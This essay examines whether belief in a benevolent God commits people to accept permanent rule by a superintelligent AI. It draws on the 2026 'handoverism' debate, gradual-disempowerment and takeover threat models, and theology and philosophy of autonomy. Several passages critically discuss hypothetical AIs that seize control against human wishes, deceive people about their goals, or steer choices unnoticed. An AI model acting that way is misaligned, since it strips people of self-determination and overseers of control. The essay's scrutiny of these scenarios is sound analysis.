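# Belief in a benevolent God and the acceptability of rule by a superior AI

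## The argument from religious belief to rule by AI

Many religious people believe that an all-knowing, all-powerful God governs the world and each life in it. They did not choose this ruler and cannot remove him, but they regard living under his rule as good for them. According to the argument from religious acceptance, believers who think people lose nothing under the permanent rule of a wise and good God should think the same of permanent rule by an AI with similar qualities. A stronger version extends this to an AI that took power without asking anyone.

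The AI in question is a superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do, and in *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to follow quickly once the companies succeed. Their essay first appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards AI as an extinction threat. They worry mainly about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity intended. They think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect everyone to die if researchers build one with anything like today's methods.

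### Survival without self-determination

Besides extinction, another bad outcome people discuss is disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. A superintelligence might take control, or be given it, and leave people alive and even comfortable. They would still lack self-determination, which is the ability of people, singly or together, to decide how they live and to change who governs them. A nation under a dictator also lacks much of this ability, but unlike a disempowered humanity, it may regain it.

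Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how humans could lose power to AI slowly, without a coup. They argue that economies and states have served human interests because they could not run without human participation. As AI replaces people in work and decision-making, the pressure to serve people weakens. Companies that profit from the change can then use their new wealth to influence law and public opinion in its favour, and those who resist the change lose out to those who do not. Kulveit and colleagues class the end of this process as an existential catastrophe, even though it requires no plot by an AI and humans may survive it.

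Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, gives a similar account of political power in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He points out that rulers have always needed soldiers willing to obey and workers willing to pay taxes. Autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could remove both needs. People might then keep voting while gradually losing real influence.

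AI looks much more dangerous to someone who counts disempowerment as a catastrophe than to someone who finds it tolerable. Suppose, for illustration, that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of permanent AI rule over a humanity that is well cared for, and a 60% chance of a future that people still direct. The first person sees a 40% chance of catastrophe, while the second sees 10% and might decide to go ahead.

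Some people building AI do compare the outcomes in this way. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God" to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he thought it much better than the outcome he feared most, in which everyone dies.

### The dispute of November 2026

In an essay published on November 11, 2026, Teslo described a view now called "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. One of her examples is the blogger Scott Alexander, who had recently set out several versions of such a future. The version he seems to prefer is titled "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's than keep giving it instructions.

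Ball had attacked the same idea in a lecture at Harvard in October, and on November 18 he published a version of it as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own. The title refers to an assumption he finds throughout the AI industry, that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people in the industry share this assumption because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball rejects the assumption, arguing that someone who held it, if told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. He also conceded that he could be wrong, and that many basic tenets of liberalism might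 have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

A week after the essay came out, the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported on opinion inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees there agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. They compare the case to self-driving cars, which give people a reason to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

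Mills also cited an old Anthropic product slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is weaker evidence than its wording suggests. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, dates it to 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traces it to a presentation on Anthropic's safety policy and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

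Executives at other companies had been speaking against handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, based his objection on the Book of Genesis. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control of AI in public, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

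Amodei responded on the day the report appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will to AI, and wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a central ruler might decide faster but people would still be wrong to accept one. He also complained that the report confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

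That complaint is fairer to some of the remarks Mills had collected than to others. Amodei recommended in a February interview that AI make safety-critical decisions, which can be described as a task. The possible future economy he sketched in 2024, in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans, is harder to describe that way. He did allow in that sketch that the AI's standards could derive from human values, though, and he has said elsewhere that people will often want to stay in charge even though they make worse decisions. Axios stood by its report.

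Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei had said in public. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Amodei's opinion would not settle what his staff think, and they do not all agree. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus. Nobody seems to have good numbers on how many people support handover. Williams repeats an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published it.

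The case for handover that Mills describes rests on competence. Amodei answers that competence is not enough, because self-determination matters even where it makes decisions slower or worse. A defender of handover could reply with the argument from religious acceptance, which is that many people already believe they live under a ruler they can never replace, and do not think they are worse off for it.

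### The premises and the two conclusions

The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

- **P1:** Many believers hold that permanent subordination to God takes nothing of value from people.
- **P2:** What they say of God they must say of any ruler with the same relevant qualities.
- **P3:** A superintelligent AI could have those qualities.
- **P4:** An AI that took control against human wishes would probably have them.
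- **C1 (from P1 to P3):** By their views, some AI rule would take nothing of value from people.
- **C2 (from C1 and P4):** By their views, survival under an AI that seized control would be no grave loss.

P1 is a strong claim about what believers think. A believer may hold that God's rule is good on the whole and still grant that people give something up under it, so P1 is true only of those who think nothing of value is lost. But if they think this because God leaves people to run their own lives and choose their own governments, their view does not support a ruler that would take over those decisions.

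P2 requires us to judge like cases alike, but it is hard to decide which qualities are "relevant". Knowledge, power and goodness are the obvious candidates, and an AI might have a good deal of each. A believer may want to add that God created the world, or that God alone deserves worship, and no AI could match God in either respect. But she needs a reason for each quality she counts as relevant, because God and an AI differ in many ways that have no bearing on whether their rule takes anything from people.

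P3 concerns only what is possible, so it would be true even if an AI with the right qualities were extremely hard to build, or hard to recognise once built. How plausible it is depends on which qualities the believer counts as relevant in P2. A short list of general qualities makes P3 easy to grant but leaves P2 as the weak point, while a long list that includes having created the world makes P2 safe but P3 false. Believers who call God all-knowing and perfectly good also mean more than that God knows far more than they do and usually means well, so a defender of the argument has to show that an imperfect ruler could be good enough for the same verdict.

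P4 is a claim about probability, and belief in God has no bearing on it. P4 depends on what goals an AI would have if it had taken control against human wishes. Bensinger and colleagues would reject it because they expect a superintelligence to have the wrong goals. The comparison with God holds only if the AI's rule is benevolent, meaning that it aims at the good of the ruled for their own sake. People's survival would be weak evidence of this. Mills notes that Elon Musk has long expected humans to become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. People keep dogs for company or to guard the house, and only sometimes for the dog's own good.

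Even if we grant P4, C2 does not strictly follow. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI which seized control would have the relevant qualities. There is still a 20% chance that it would lack them, and if it did, nobody could remove it. "No grave loss" describes only the likely case, and anyone deciding whether to run the risk also has to consider the unlikely one.

### What believers are committed to and what they will accept

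As set out above, the argument is a moral one about what believers are committed to. A person who accepts P1 and P2 must accept C1 if P3 is true, even if she dislikes C1 and has never thought about AI. To avoid C1, she must reject a premise, most naturally by naming a relevant difference between God and any possible AI. The evidence for and against this version comes from theology and moral philosophy. It gives people who reject P1, such as atheists, no reason to accept C1, although they could still learn something from it about how far a common outlook can accommodate AI rule.

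A psychological version of the argument predicts that people who believe in a benevolent God will be readier than others to accept rule by a superior AI. It replaces P2, the principle of consistency, with a claim about habit, that people used to trusting one superior mind will carry that trust over to another. This claim has to be tested with surveys and experiments rather than arguments about God's nature.

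Either version could be true while the other is false. A believer might be committed to C1 and still find it repugnant, perhaps because she sees a machine in that position as a false god. Other believers might readily trust an AI and be mistaken to do so, because they overlooked a difference between God and an AI that their own theology makes plain. A poll of churchgoers' trust in AI would therefore neither refute nor prove the moral version. The religious vocabulary of the November dispute is poor evidence for either version. Someone at Anthropic wrote "god in a box" on a slide, but the case for handover that Mills reports starts from what AI can do and has no premise about God.

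### Chosen rule and seized rule

C1 is much easier to defend than C2, because a single possible case would make it true. The most favourable case is an AI that really is benevolent and that people have chosen to give authority. Alexander's proposal is close to this. C2 concerns an AI that seized control, and such an AI would almost always be misaligned, since few makers intend their AI to overthrow them. Mills ends her report with a similar contrast between the older debate about how to stop rogue machines from destroying humanity and the newer one about whether people should yield willingly. A believer can therefore consistently accept C1 and reject C2.

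Benevolence and choice are two separate differences, and an AI ruler could have one without the other. People might choose an AI that had deceived them about its goals. Or a benevolent AI might take over without being asked because it judged that people were about to ruin themselves. The second case is awkward for believers, because people didn't choose God as their ruler either. If believers object to the AI because people never agreed to its rule, they have to explain why God may rule without agreement and an AI may not.

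The slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe fits neither conclusion well. Nobody chooses the outcome or seizes power, and at the end there may be no ruler, only firms and states that no longer need people. Believers who accept God's rule accept the rule of someone who knows and cares for them. Even if they are right to do so, it is hard to see how their reasons could apply to an economy.

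It is also unclear who would choose a "handover". Teslo asks how most of humanity would give its consent, and Williams describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the general public. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, asked Amodei whether any country's public would opt for a technology designed to replace its labour, and believes that none would. If a few companies chose to give an AI authority over everyone, the rest of humanity would be in much the same position as if the AI had seized control, since nobody would have asked them. Mowshowitz doubts that the companies have any workable way to build superintelligence and keep people in charge of it. If he is right, people who want to refuse such a ruler have to do so before anyone builds it.

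## What believers accept when they accept God's authority

P1 is about permanent subordination to God, which can mean several things. Religious people submit to God by obeying his commands, trusting him to govern events, and acknowledging that they depend on him for their existence.

A Jew who keeps the Sabbath because God commanded it is obeying a command she could break, as many Jews do. A Christian who loses his job and believes that God has some purpose in it is trusting in providence, God's knowing and caring government of the world and of each life in it. If that government exists, he cannot leave it and can choose only his attitude towards it. The Stoics, whose ideas about providence early Christians borrowed, compared this position to that of a dog tied to a cart, which can run along or be dragged, as Fergusson (2022) recounts in *Providence*. Dependence on God for existence goes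 deeper, and no subjects have ever depended on a king or parliament in that way. Many theologians believe that God keeps things in being from moment to moment, and that anything he stopped sustaining would vanish.

People can disobey God without escaping his government, as an argument in Calvin's *Institutes of the Christian Religion* illustrates. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century reformer whose teaching shaped the Reformed churches, thought that nothing happens unless God wills it. His opponents asked why anyone should then punish a murderer, who had only carried out God's will. Calvin replied that people obey God by following the commands in his word, which the murderer had broken out of malice, even if God put the crime to good use.

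### Aquinas and the dignity of causing things

In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century friar Thomas Aquinas tried to explain how God could govern everything and still leave creatures something to do. In the part translated in New Advent's *The providence of God*, he divides government into a plan and its execution. God makes the plan himself, down to the smallest detail, but carries much of it out through creatures that have real powers of their own, such as fire's power to heat water or a judge's power to decide a case. Theologians call these creatures "secondary causes" and God the "primary cause", because he gives them their existence and power and acts through them.

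Aquinas's God shares the work of governing with creatures out of generosity, so that they too may have "the dignity of causality". He does not need them the way a king, who cannot be everywhere, needs ministers. In a later part of the *Summa*, translated in the University of Notre Dame's *The Governance of Things in General*, Aquinas compares God to a teacher who makes his students able to teach others. Aquinas reasons that it is better to be good and bring about good in others than only to be good, so a governor who wants the best for his subjects will let them do some of the good themselves.

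Aquinas thinks God governs people differently from things that lack knowledge, which are directed as an archer directs an arrow. People know what they are aiming at and choose how to get there, so God governs them with commands, prohibitions, rewards and punishments. He also moves them from within, which Aquinas considers compatible with their governing themselves.

Aquinas holds that people's free choices fall within God's plan because God also causes them. A verse in the book of Sirach seems to put people outside God's government altogether, since it describes God as leaving man "in the hand of his own counsel". Aquinas takes it to mean only that, unlike natural things, people have no single course fixed for them and can deliberate and choose. In *De veritate*, an earlier work, he writes that God gives man providence over his own acts, and that this does not exclude God's providence over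 the same acts.

Christians have long disputed whether this leaves people free. On the favourable reading that Fergusson sets out, God's action does not compete with human action, because God causes people to be free agents without overriding their agency. The objection is that people ordinarily think they could have chosen otherwise, and it is hard to see how they could if God carries out an eternal plan through their choices. Eastern Orthodox theologians have been more careful to separate what God wills from what he only permits, and they attribute human choices to the people who make them. Open theists, who have been influential among evangelical Protestants since the 1990s, think God cannot both respect people's freedom and guarantee what they will do with it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism*, they believe he takes the risk that people will reject him.

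Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, tried to reconcile God's full control with full human freedom. In his theory, God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and creates the world in which those free choices lead to the results he wants. Critics reply that if a choice is free, there is no fact beforehand about how it would go, so there is nothing for God to know. Likewise, a ruler who predicts people well and arranges their circumstances never has to give an order. A superintelligence might be able to do this imperfectly.

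Aquinas holds that God's care for the world allows some people to come to harm. Someone who looks after a single thing protects it from all the harm he can, whereas someone who provides for the whole world allows some harms for the sake of the whole. Lions could not live if no animals died, and there would be no patient martyrs without tyrants to persecute them. Aquinas adds that God lets nothing prevent the final salvation of the just. A believer who accepts this account accepts God's rule even though he permits tyranny, and she trusts that he has good reasons.

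Modern Catholic teaching keeps both sides of Aquinas's view. The section on providence in the US bishops' conference (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* emphasises God's sovereignty over events and recalls that Jesus asked for "childlike abandonment" to the Father's care. It also says that God gives creatures "the dignity of acting on their own" and lets people share in his providence by entrusting the earth to them. People often cooperate with God without realising it, but they can also do so deliberately, through their actions, prayers and sufferings. The Catechism teaches that God is at work in all of these acts, and that this adds to people's dignity because a creature cut off from its origin could do nothing.

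The USCCB's *Catechism* later teaches that God has not kept all power for himself but gives each creature the tasks it is capable of, and that human governments should do the same. A Catholic who takes this seriously has reason to admire God's rule partly for how much it leaves to others.

### Calvin's stronger view of God's control

Calvin wrote that God directs every event, including each drop of rain. He feared that talk of creatures' own powers would make God a ruler in name only. He also rejected the idea that God gives people the power to move and lets them decide where to go, because this would make man "a partner with God".

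Calvin extended God's control to what people think and want. In the *Institutes* (CCEL), he writes that God governs "the counsels and wills of men" so that they move exactly along the course he has set. His example is a merchant who carelessly strays from his companions in a forest, wanders into a den of robbers and is murdered. Calvin held that God had decreed the death, not merely foreseen it, even though it looks like bad luck. In *Divine and Human Agency in Calvin's Institutes*, Theus (2021) finds God's control in Calvin so complete that "permission" is the wrong word for God's relation to evil.

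Calvin's critics called this Stoic fate. He answered that the Stoics believed in a chain of causes within nature, whereas he believed in a wise ruler who had decided what to do and was now doing it. He also thought that people should still see doctors and avoid roads full of robbers, even though God had already fixed the day of their death. He argued that God, who set the limits of each life, also entrusted each person with the care of it and supplied warnings and remedies, so a person might survive a danger because he took the remedy.

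Calvin tells people not to demand that God account for himself, and to treat God's will as their only rule of justice even when his reasons are hidden. Philosophers have asked whether people who defer to God in this way can still have moral autonomy. Calvin meant the doctrine as a comfort, and Fergusson explains why it worked as one in cities such as Geneva and Strasbourg, where religious refugees wanted assurance that God was still carrying out his purpose. In settled times it could be oppressive, as when a Protestant directory of 1647 told ministers to ask sick people to consider whether God had made them ill because of some fault of theirs. Fergusson adds that Christians who saw God's intention in every event tended to see it in the existing order too, including social hierarchy, imperial expansion and even slavery.

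Among these Christian views, Calvin's comes closest to the total subordination that P1 seems to describe, because he holds that God decides everything. Still, Calvin's God carries out his will through people's own wishes and choices. Fergusson thinks Calvin was closer to the medieval theologians than his reputation suggests. That seems right on this point, since Aquinas also places every free choice within God's plan, though he puts more emphasis on the agency God gives to creatures and less on the certainty of God's control than Calvin does.

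### Jewish texts on protest and coercion

Some Jewish texts leave more room for people to object. In Genesis 18, God lets Abraham know that he might destroy the city of Sodom for its wickedness. Abraham asks whether God would sweep away the righteous with the wicked, and whether the judge of all the earth shouldn't do what is just. God agrees to spare the city if it contains fifty righteous people, and Abraham bargains him down in steps to ten. God destroys Sodom anyway, apparently because it had fewer than ten. Abraham calls himself dust and ashes and never denies that the decision is God's, but he holds God to a standard of justice, which is hard to reconcile with Calvin's advice.

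The rabbis of the *Babylonian Talmud*, a collection of Jewish law and commentary from late antiquity, also asked whether people had ever agreed to God's law. In Exodus, the Israelites stand at the foot of Mount Sinai to receive the Torah, God's teaching and law, but the Hebrew can mean that they stood *under* the mountain. Rabbi Avdimi took this literally and taught that God overturned the mountain above them like a tub and told them to accept the Torah or be buried there.

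Rabbi Aha called Avdimi's account a strong protest against the Torah. Novick (2015) explains in *Standing Under Sinai* that Aha's word for "protest" is a legal term for a document in which witnesses testify that someone made a deal against his will. If Avdimi is right, Israel could cancel the agreement. Novick adds that, according to another passage in the Talmud, Israel also could not claim credit for accepting the Torah, because it had no choice.

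The Talmud also records an answer from a rabbi named Rava. He argued that even if God forced the covenant on Israel at Sinai, the Jews accepted it again under the Persian king Ahasuerus, when, according to the book of Esther, they confirmed what they had taken upon themselves. Rava does not deny that coercion matters, but he thinks the later acceptance made up for it.

A defender of C2 might borrow this answer and suggest that people could ratify an AI's seizure of power afterwards. But people would have to be able to refuse, and it would be hard to tell whether they could if the AI controlled what they heard and feared.

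Other commentators were less worried by the threat. In Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Compulsory Love*, one of them argues that God used force so that nobody could later revoke the covenant, since people who are free to accept something are also free to reject it. He cites the biblical law that a man who rapes an unmarried woman must marry her and may never send her away, and argues that God likewise can never dismiss the people he forced. The comparison is ugly, but it does place a permanent obligation on the side that used force. Novick finds another idea in Avdimi's story, that the Torah was part of what made the Israelites a people. If so, nobody was in a position to agree to it beforehand, and one could say the same about being created.

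Some rabbis in the Talmud also defend trust without full knowledge. In Exodus the Israelites promise to "do" what God commands before they promise to "hear" it, and the rabbis describe angels crowning them for this. A critic tells Rava that the Israelites were rash and should have listened first, then accepted only if they were able. Rava replies that people who walk in integrity can rely on it to guide them. This is hard to reconcile with Avdimi's story on the same page, since people so eager to agree would not have needed threatening. The Tosafot, a group of medieval commentators cited in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *He Overturned the Mountain upon Them*, suggested that God feared the Israelites would back out when they saw the fire on the mountain.

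In another Talmudic story, translated in Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, the rabbis overrule God. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether a certain kind of oven can become ritually impure. When argument fails, he calls on miracles. A carob tree uproots itself, a stream runs backwards and the walls of the study hall begin to fall, but the others accept none of this as evidence. Then a heavenly voice declares that Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God has already given the Torah, which tells people to follow the majority, so they need not listen to a voice. God is later reported to have smiled and said that his children had triumphed over him.

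The rabbis in this story claim a power that God gave them, so they are not rejecting his authority. They use that power only to interpret his law, and nothing in the story suggests that they could also outvote him on how he governs events. At the end of the story, the majority ostracises Eliezer, crops fail when he weeps, and the leader of the rabbis eventually dies after Eliezer prays. Jeffrey Rubenstein, quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*, concludes that God accepts majority rule but not as an excuse for causing pain.

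### Submission and trust in Islam

The word *islam* means submission, and a Muslim is someone who submits. In verse 7:171, the Qur'an describes God raising the mountain over the Israelites. In the next verse, God summons all the future descendants of Adam and asks them, "Am I not your Lord?" They answer that he is. God does this so that nobody can plead ignorance on the day of judgement. He seems to be establishing that people knew who their Lord was, rather than asking whether they wanted one.

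Muslims call trust in God's care *tawakkul*. According to a well-known report, a man asked Muhammad whether to tie up his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad told him to tie it and trust in God. Al-Tirmidhi, who included the report in his ninth-century collection, also recorded an earlier scholar's doubts that it was authentic. But in verse 3:159 of the Qur'an, God similarly tells Muhammad to consult his followers, make up his mind and then put his trust in God.

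In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, the Persian theologian al-Ghazali (died 1111) distinguished three degrees of trust in God. In the first, a person trusts God as he would a good lawyer. In the second, he trusts God as a small child trusts its mother. In the third, he is as passive in God's hands as a corpse in the hands of the person washing it. But al-Ghazali also thought that a hungry man who will not reach for the food in front of him is mad, and should not call his refusal trust.

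Muslim theologians have also disagreed about who causes human acts. The Mu'tazila, an early school, thought that people must produce their own acts, because otherwise it would be unjust of God to punish them. The Ash'ari school, to which al-Ghazali belonged, taught that God creates every act and the person only "acquires" it. A Muslim of either school would still take practical precautions, such as tying up a camel so that it doesn't stray.

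The sources differ on how far people may argue with God. In the Qur'an, Abraham pleads for the people of Lot, who lived in Sodom, and is told to stop because God has already given the command. But in accounts of Muhammad's ascent to heaven, God reduces the number of required daily prayers from fifty to five after Moses repeatedly sends Muhammad back to ask for fewer.

### The monkey and the kitten in Sri Vaishnavism

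Sri Vaishnavas are Hindus, mostly in South India, who worship Vishnu together with the goddess Sri. Their leading theologian, Ramanuja, taught in the eleventh and twelfth centuries that the world and all souls are God's body, and that God sustains and directs them as a soul does its body. Sri Vaishnavas hope to escape the cycle of rebirth by surrendering to God. They cite a verse near the end of the *Bhagavad Gita* in which the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna to give up all his duties and take refuge in him alone. Three verses earlier, Krishna tells Arjuna to think over what he has heard and then do as he wishes.

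After Ramanuja, his followers split over several questions, including whether surrender is something a person does. The northern school, which follows Vedanta Desika, compares the soul to a baby monkey, which has to hold on to its mother while she carries it. In this school's view, God saves people, but they must perform an act of surrender that gives him an occasion to do so. The southern school, which follows Pillai Lokacharya, compares the soul to a kitten, which its mother picks up by the neck while it does nothing. This school argues that people need only stop resisting, because if they had to do something first, they would be treating their surrender as something given in exchange for God's grace.

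This dispute is about salvation, and members of the southern school still cook their own meals and run their own businesses. But Sri Vaishnavas of both schools accept permanent subordination, and even hope for it, because they describe liberation as serving God for ever.

### Other power in Shinran's Buddhism

Shinran, who founded the largest school of Japanese Pure Land Buddhism in the thirteenth century, took a position much like the kitten's, but without a creator God. Pure Land Buddhists rely on Amida, a buddha who vowed that people who entrusted themselves to him and called on him would be reborn in his Pure Land, where they could reach enlightenment. They call Amida's power "other power" and contrast it with "self power", a person's own efforts at meditation and good conduct. After twenty years as a monk, Shinran decided that his own efforts would never be enough. He taught that even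 a person's trust in Amida is a gift from Amida.

Shinran admits in the *Tannisho*, a collection of his sayings, that he does not know whether calling on Amida will take him to the Pure Land or to hell. He says he would have no regrets even if his teacher had deceived him, because no other practice was within his power and he was bound for hell anyway. He did not claim to have checked that Amida was reliable. Some of his followers concluded that they could do wrong freely, since Amida would save them whatever they did. Shinran told them not to develop a taste for poison just because there is an antidote.

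Amida did not make the world, does not run it, and has no laws for people to obey. People rely on him only for enlightenment. The relationship also does not stay unequal, because Shinran taught that people born in the Pure Land become buddhas themselves and return to help others. P1 does not describe this kind of reliance, even though Shinran's language of surrender is as strong as any Christian's.

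### What God's rule leaves to people

All of these believers still make decisions. They tie up their camels, call doctors and argue about whether an oven is ritually pure, and belief in providence does not by itself stop them from changing their government. Even someone who thinks God settles the result of every election has to decide how to vote. So the subordination they accept is compatible with self-determination, at least as they experience it, and being content with it does not commit them to accepting disempowerment by an AI.

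The argument has more force against a believer who agrees with Calvin or Molina. If God's complete control over her choices takes nothing from her, she must explain what would be wrong with an AI that steered everyone's choices without their noticing. Aquinas offers the beginning of an answer. An archer forces the arrow onto a course that is not natural to it, whereas God gives a creature its nature. An AI that steered people would be more like the archer, because the people it acted on would already have wills. But parents and teachers also influence people from outside, often for the better, so she would still need to explain why the AI's influence was worse than theirs.

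Believers differ more over protest. Abraham and the rabbis argue with God and sometimes get what they ask for, while Calvin recommends silence. Not all Christians have followed him. The Psalms and the book of Job are full of complaint, and Fergusson thinks the traditional Western doctrine of providence has not easily accommodated it. A believer who values the right to complain to God may not accept a ruler that refuses to listen.

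Consent matters less to God's government than to human governments. In these traditions, except for the Pure Land school, which has no divine governor, God rules the world without waiting for permission. He asks for people's agreement when he wants something from them that he could not get by force. In the USCCB's *Catechism*, God lets people make their own decisions so that they may seek him of their own accord, and the rabbis saw that Israel could take no credit for accepting God's law while he held a mountain over them. A ruler that wanted only to keep people safe and healthy would not have this reason to ask them first.

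## Whether people lose anything by living under God

Believers can reject P1, and with it C1, by admitting that people lose something of value by living under God. Some critics of religion think that people who submit to God give up their moral autonomy, because they stop acting on their own judgment of what is right. Others think that even a perfect ruler who never gave an order would make people's lives worse in some ways, since nobody could have secrets from him or be his equal.

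Suppose Mara lives on a large estate whose owner foresees everything she needs. Food arrives before she is hungry, and a doctor before she feels ill. The owner always knows where she is and what she is thinking. He is kind, knows far more than she does, and wants what is good for her. Mara did not choose to live there and can never leave. Many people would pity her, but most of this description also fits a believer's life under God.

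### Kant on giving oneself the moral law

Much of the debate about autonomy goes back to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he calls a will autonomous if it gives itself the law it follows, and heteronomous if it takes its law from something else, such as a desire or another person's threats. To adapt one of his examples, a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers would have no reason to do so if he stopped needing them. If he charges fair prices because he sees that he could not want everyone to cheat, the rule comes from his own reason. Kant thought that reason gives every rational being the same moral law, so autonomy in his sense does not mean doing as one likes.

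Someone who obeys God only to reach heaven or avoid hell is like the shopkeeper who fears losing customers. Kant also rejected the theory that a perfect divine will makes actions right by commanding them. He argued that we cannot observe God's perfection, so we would have to judge God's will by moral ideas we already had, which would make the theory circular. Without those ideas, we could think of God only as a powerful, vengeful ruler who wanted glory, which would be a terrible basis for morality.

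But Kant thought that people could have a God and keep their autonomy. He also wrote that we should recognise our duties as God's commands. Hare, in *Kant on Recognizing Our Duties as God's Commands*, tries to reconcile these views with a notion of "autonomous submission" to God's moral authority. Kant also gave his ideal community of rational beings, the "kingdom of ends", a head who is subject to nobody else's will. The other members can remain autonomous under this head because they also give themselves the law he gives them. Similarly, Mara could autonomously follow a rule against lying, even if the owner had made it, so long as she saw for herself that lying was wrong.

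### Rachels's argument from worship

James Rachels, an American philosopher, thought that nobody could worship God and remain autonomous. Rachels (1971), in *God and Human Attitudes*, began with a remark of Kant's that kneeling is contrary to human dignity, even as a sign of reverence for heavenly things. He gave a later version of the argument in *God and Moral Autonomy* (1997), with the same three steps:

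1. Any being who is God must be a fitting object of worship.
2. Nothing could be a fitting object of worship, because worship requires people to abandon their role as autonomous moral agents.
3. Therefore, no being could be God.

Rachels treats "God" as a title, like "president", which only a perfectly good, wise and powerful being can hold. People who give a being this title also accept that he has an unlimited claim on their obedience. Rachels compares worship to the ceremony in which an English prince kneels before the queen, receives a crown and swears loyalty to her. The queen could break an egg into his palm instead, as long as everyone understood that he was accepting the role of prince and its duties. In worship, people accept the role of God's child, which takes priority over all their other roles. When God told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, Abraham put the command before his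 own sense of right and wrong, and he was about to kill Isaac when God stopped him.

According to Rachels, a moral agent is committed above all to doing what she thinks is right. She may still take advice, and may even follow it blindly if she is ignorant or short of time. But if she decides always to follow someone's directions, whatever her conscience tells her, she has given up moral thinking. Rachels thinks this is true whether she hands her judgment over to the law, to custom or to God.

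Rachels argued for atheism, but only the second step of his argument bears on P1. If worship requires people to give up their autonomy, believers lose something by worshipping, whether or not God exists, though they might still think the loss worthwhile.

One of the objections Rachels answers is that God might tell people only to follow their own consciences. He replies that worshippers would still be committed to giving up their autonomy if God ever asked them to. This is a rather small loss, since a person could live her whole life by her own judgment and never have to act on the commitment.

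Another objection is that sin has corrupted people's judgment, so they should trust God's instead. Rachels points out that to do this, they would still have to make at least one moral judgment of their own, that whatever this being requires is right. He also considers the idea that conscience is God's voice, so that people obey God whenever they follow it. He says God would then be tricking people by manipulating their thoughts from outside while they believed they were governing themselves. Aquinas would deny that God acts on people from outside.

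The most natural objection is that a perfectly good God would never command anything wrong, so people who obey him only do what they should have done anyway. Rachels answers that people cannot recognise a being as God without first judging that his commands are right. If a command seems wrong by their best judgment, they have good reason to deny that the being who gave it is God.

### Replies from Quinn and Adams

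That last answer seems to give believers what they need. The American philosopher Philip Quinn thought that Rachels's argument was unsound and that the puzzle behind it was not very hard to solve. In *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* (1975), he denies the premise that worship requires people to give up their autonomy. A believer can hold that she must obey every genuine command of God, and that no command she finds morally unacceptable on reflection is genuine. She then never has to choose between God and her conscience. In the same way, Mara might resolve to do whatever the owner asked. If she found a note in his handwriting with an order to turn away a sick child, she could conclude that somebody had forged it.

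Rachels could reply that someone who checks every command before obeying it has not really submitted. But many believers do not think of worship that way. Rachels takes the story of Abraham bargaining with God over Sodom to show Abraham stepping out of his role as God's subject. But the rabbis who told of overruling a heavenly voice also worshipped God, and they did not think they had stopped doing so. Rachels's account of worship fits these rabbis much less well than it fits Calvin, who told people to treat God's will as their only rule of justice.

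The story of Isaac is a harder case for Quinn's reply. Kant wrote that Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's. A believer who follows this advice keeps her autonomy, but she has to find fault with a man whom Jews, Christians and Muslims have admired for his obedience. Søren Kierkegaard took Abraham's side and held that it is not wrong for Abraham to kill his son if God commands it. Quinn (2002) later argued that Robert Adams, who preferred Kant's solution, had not shown it to be better than Kierkegaard's. Believers who agree with Kierkegaard seem to have given up moral autonomy, although they would probably not regret it.

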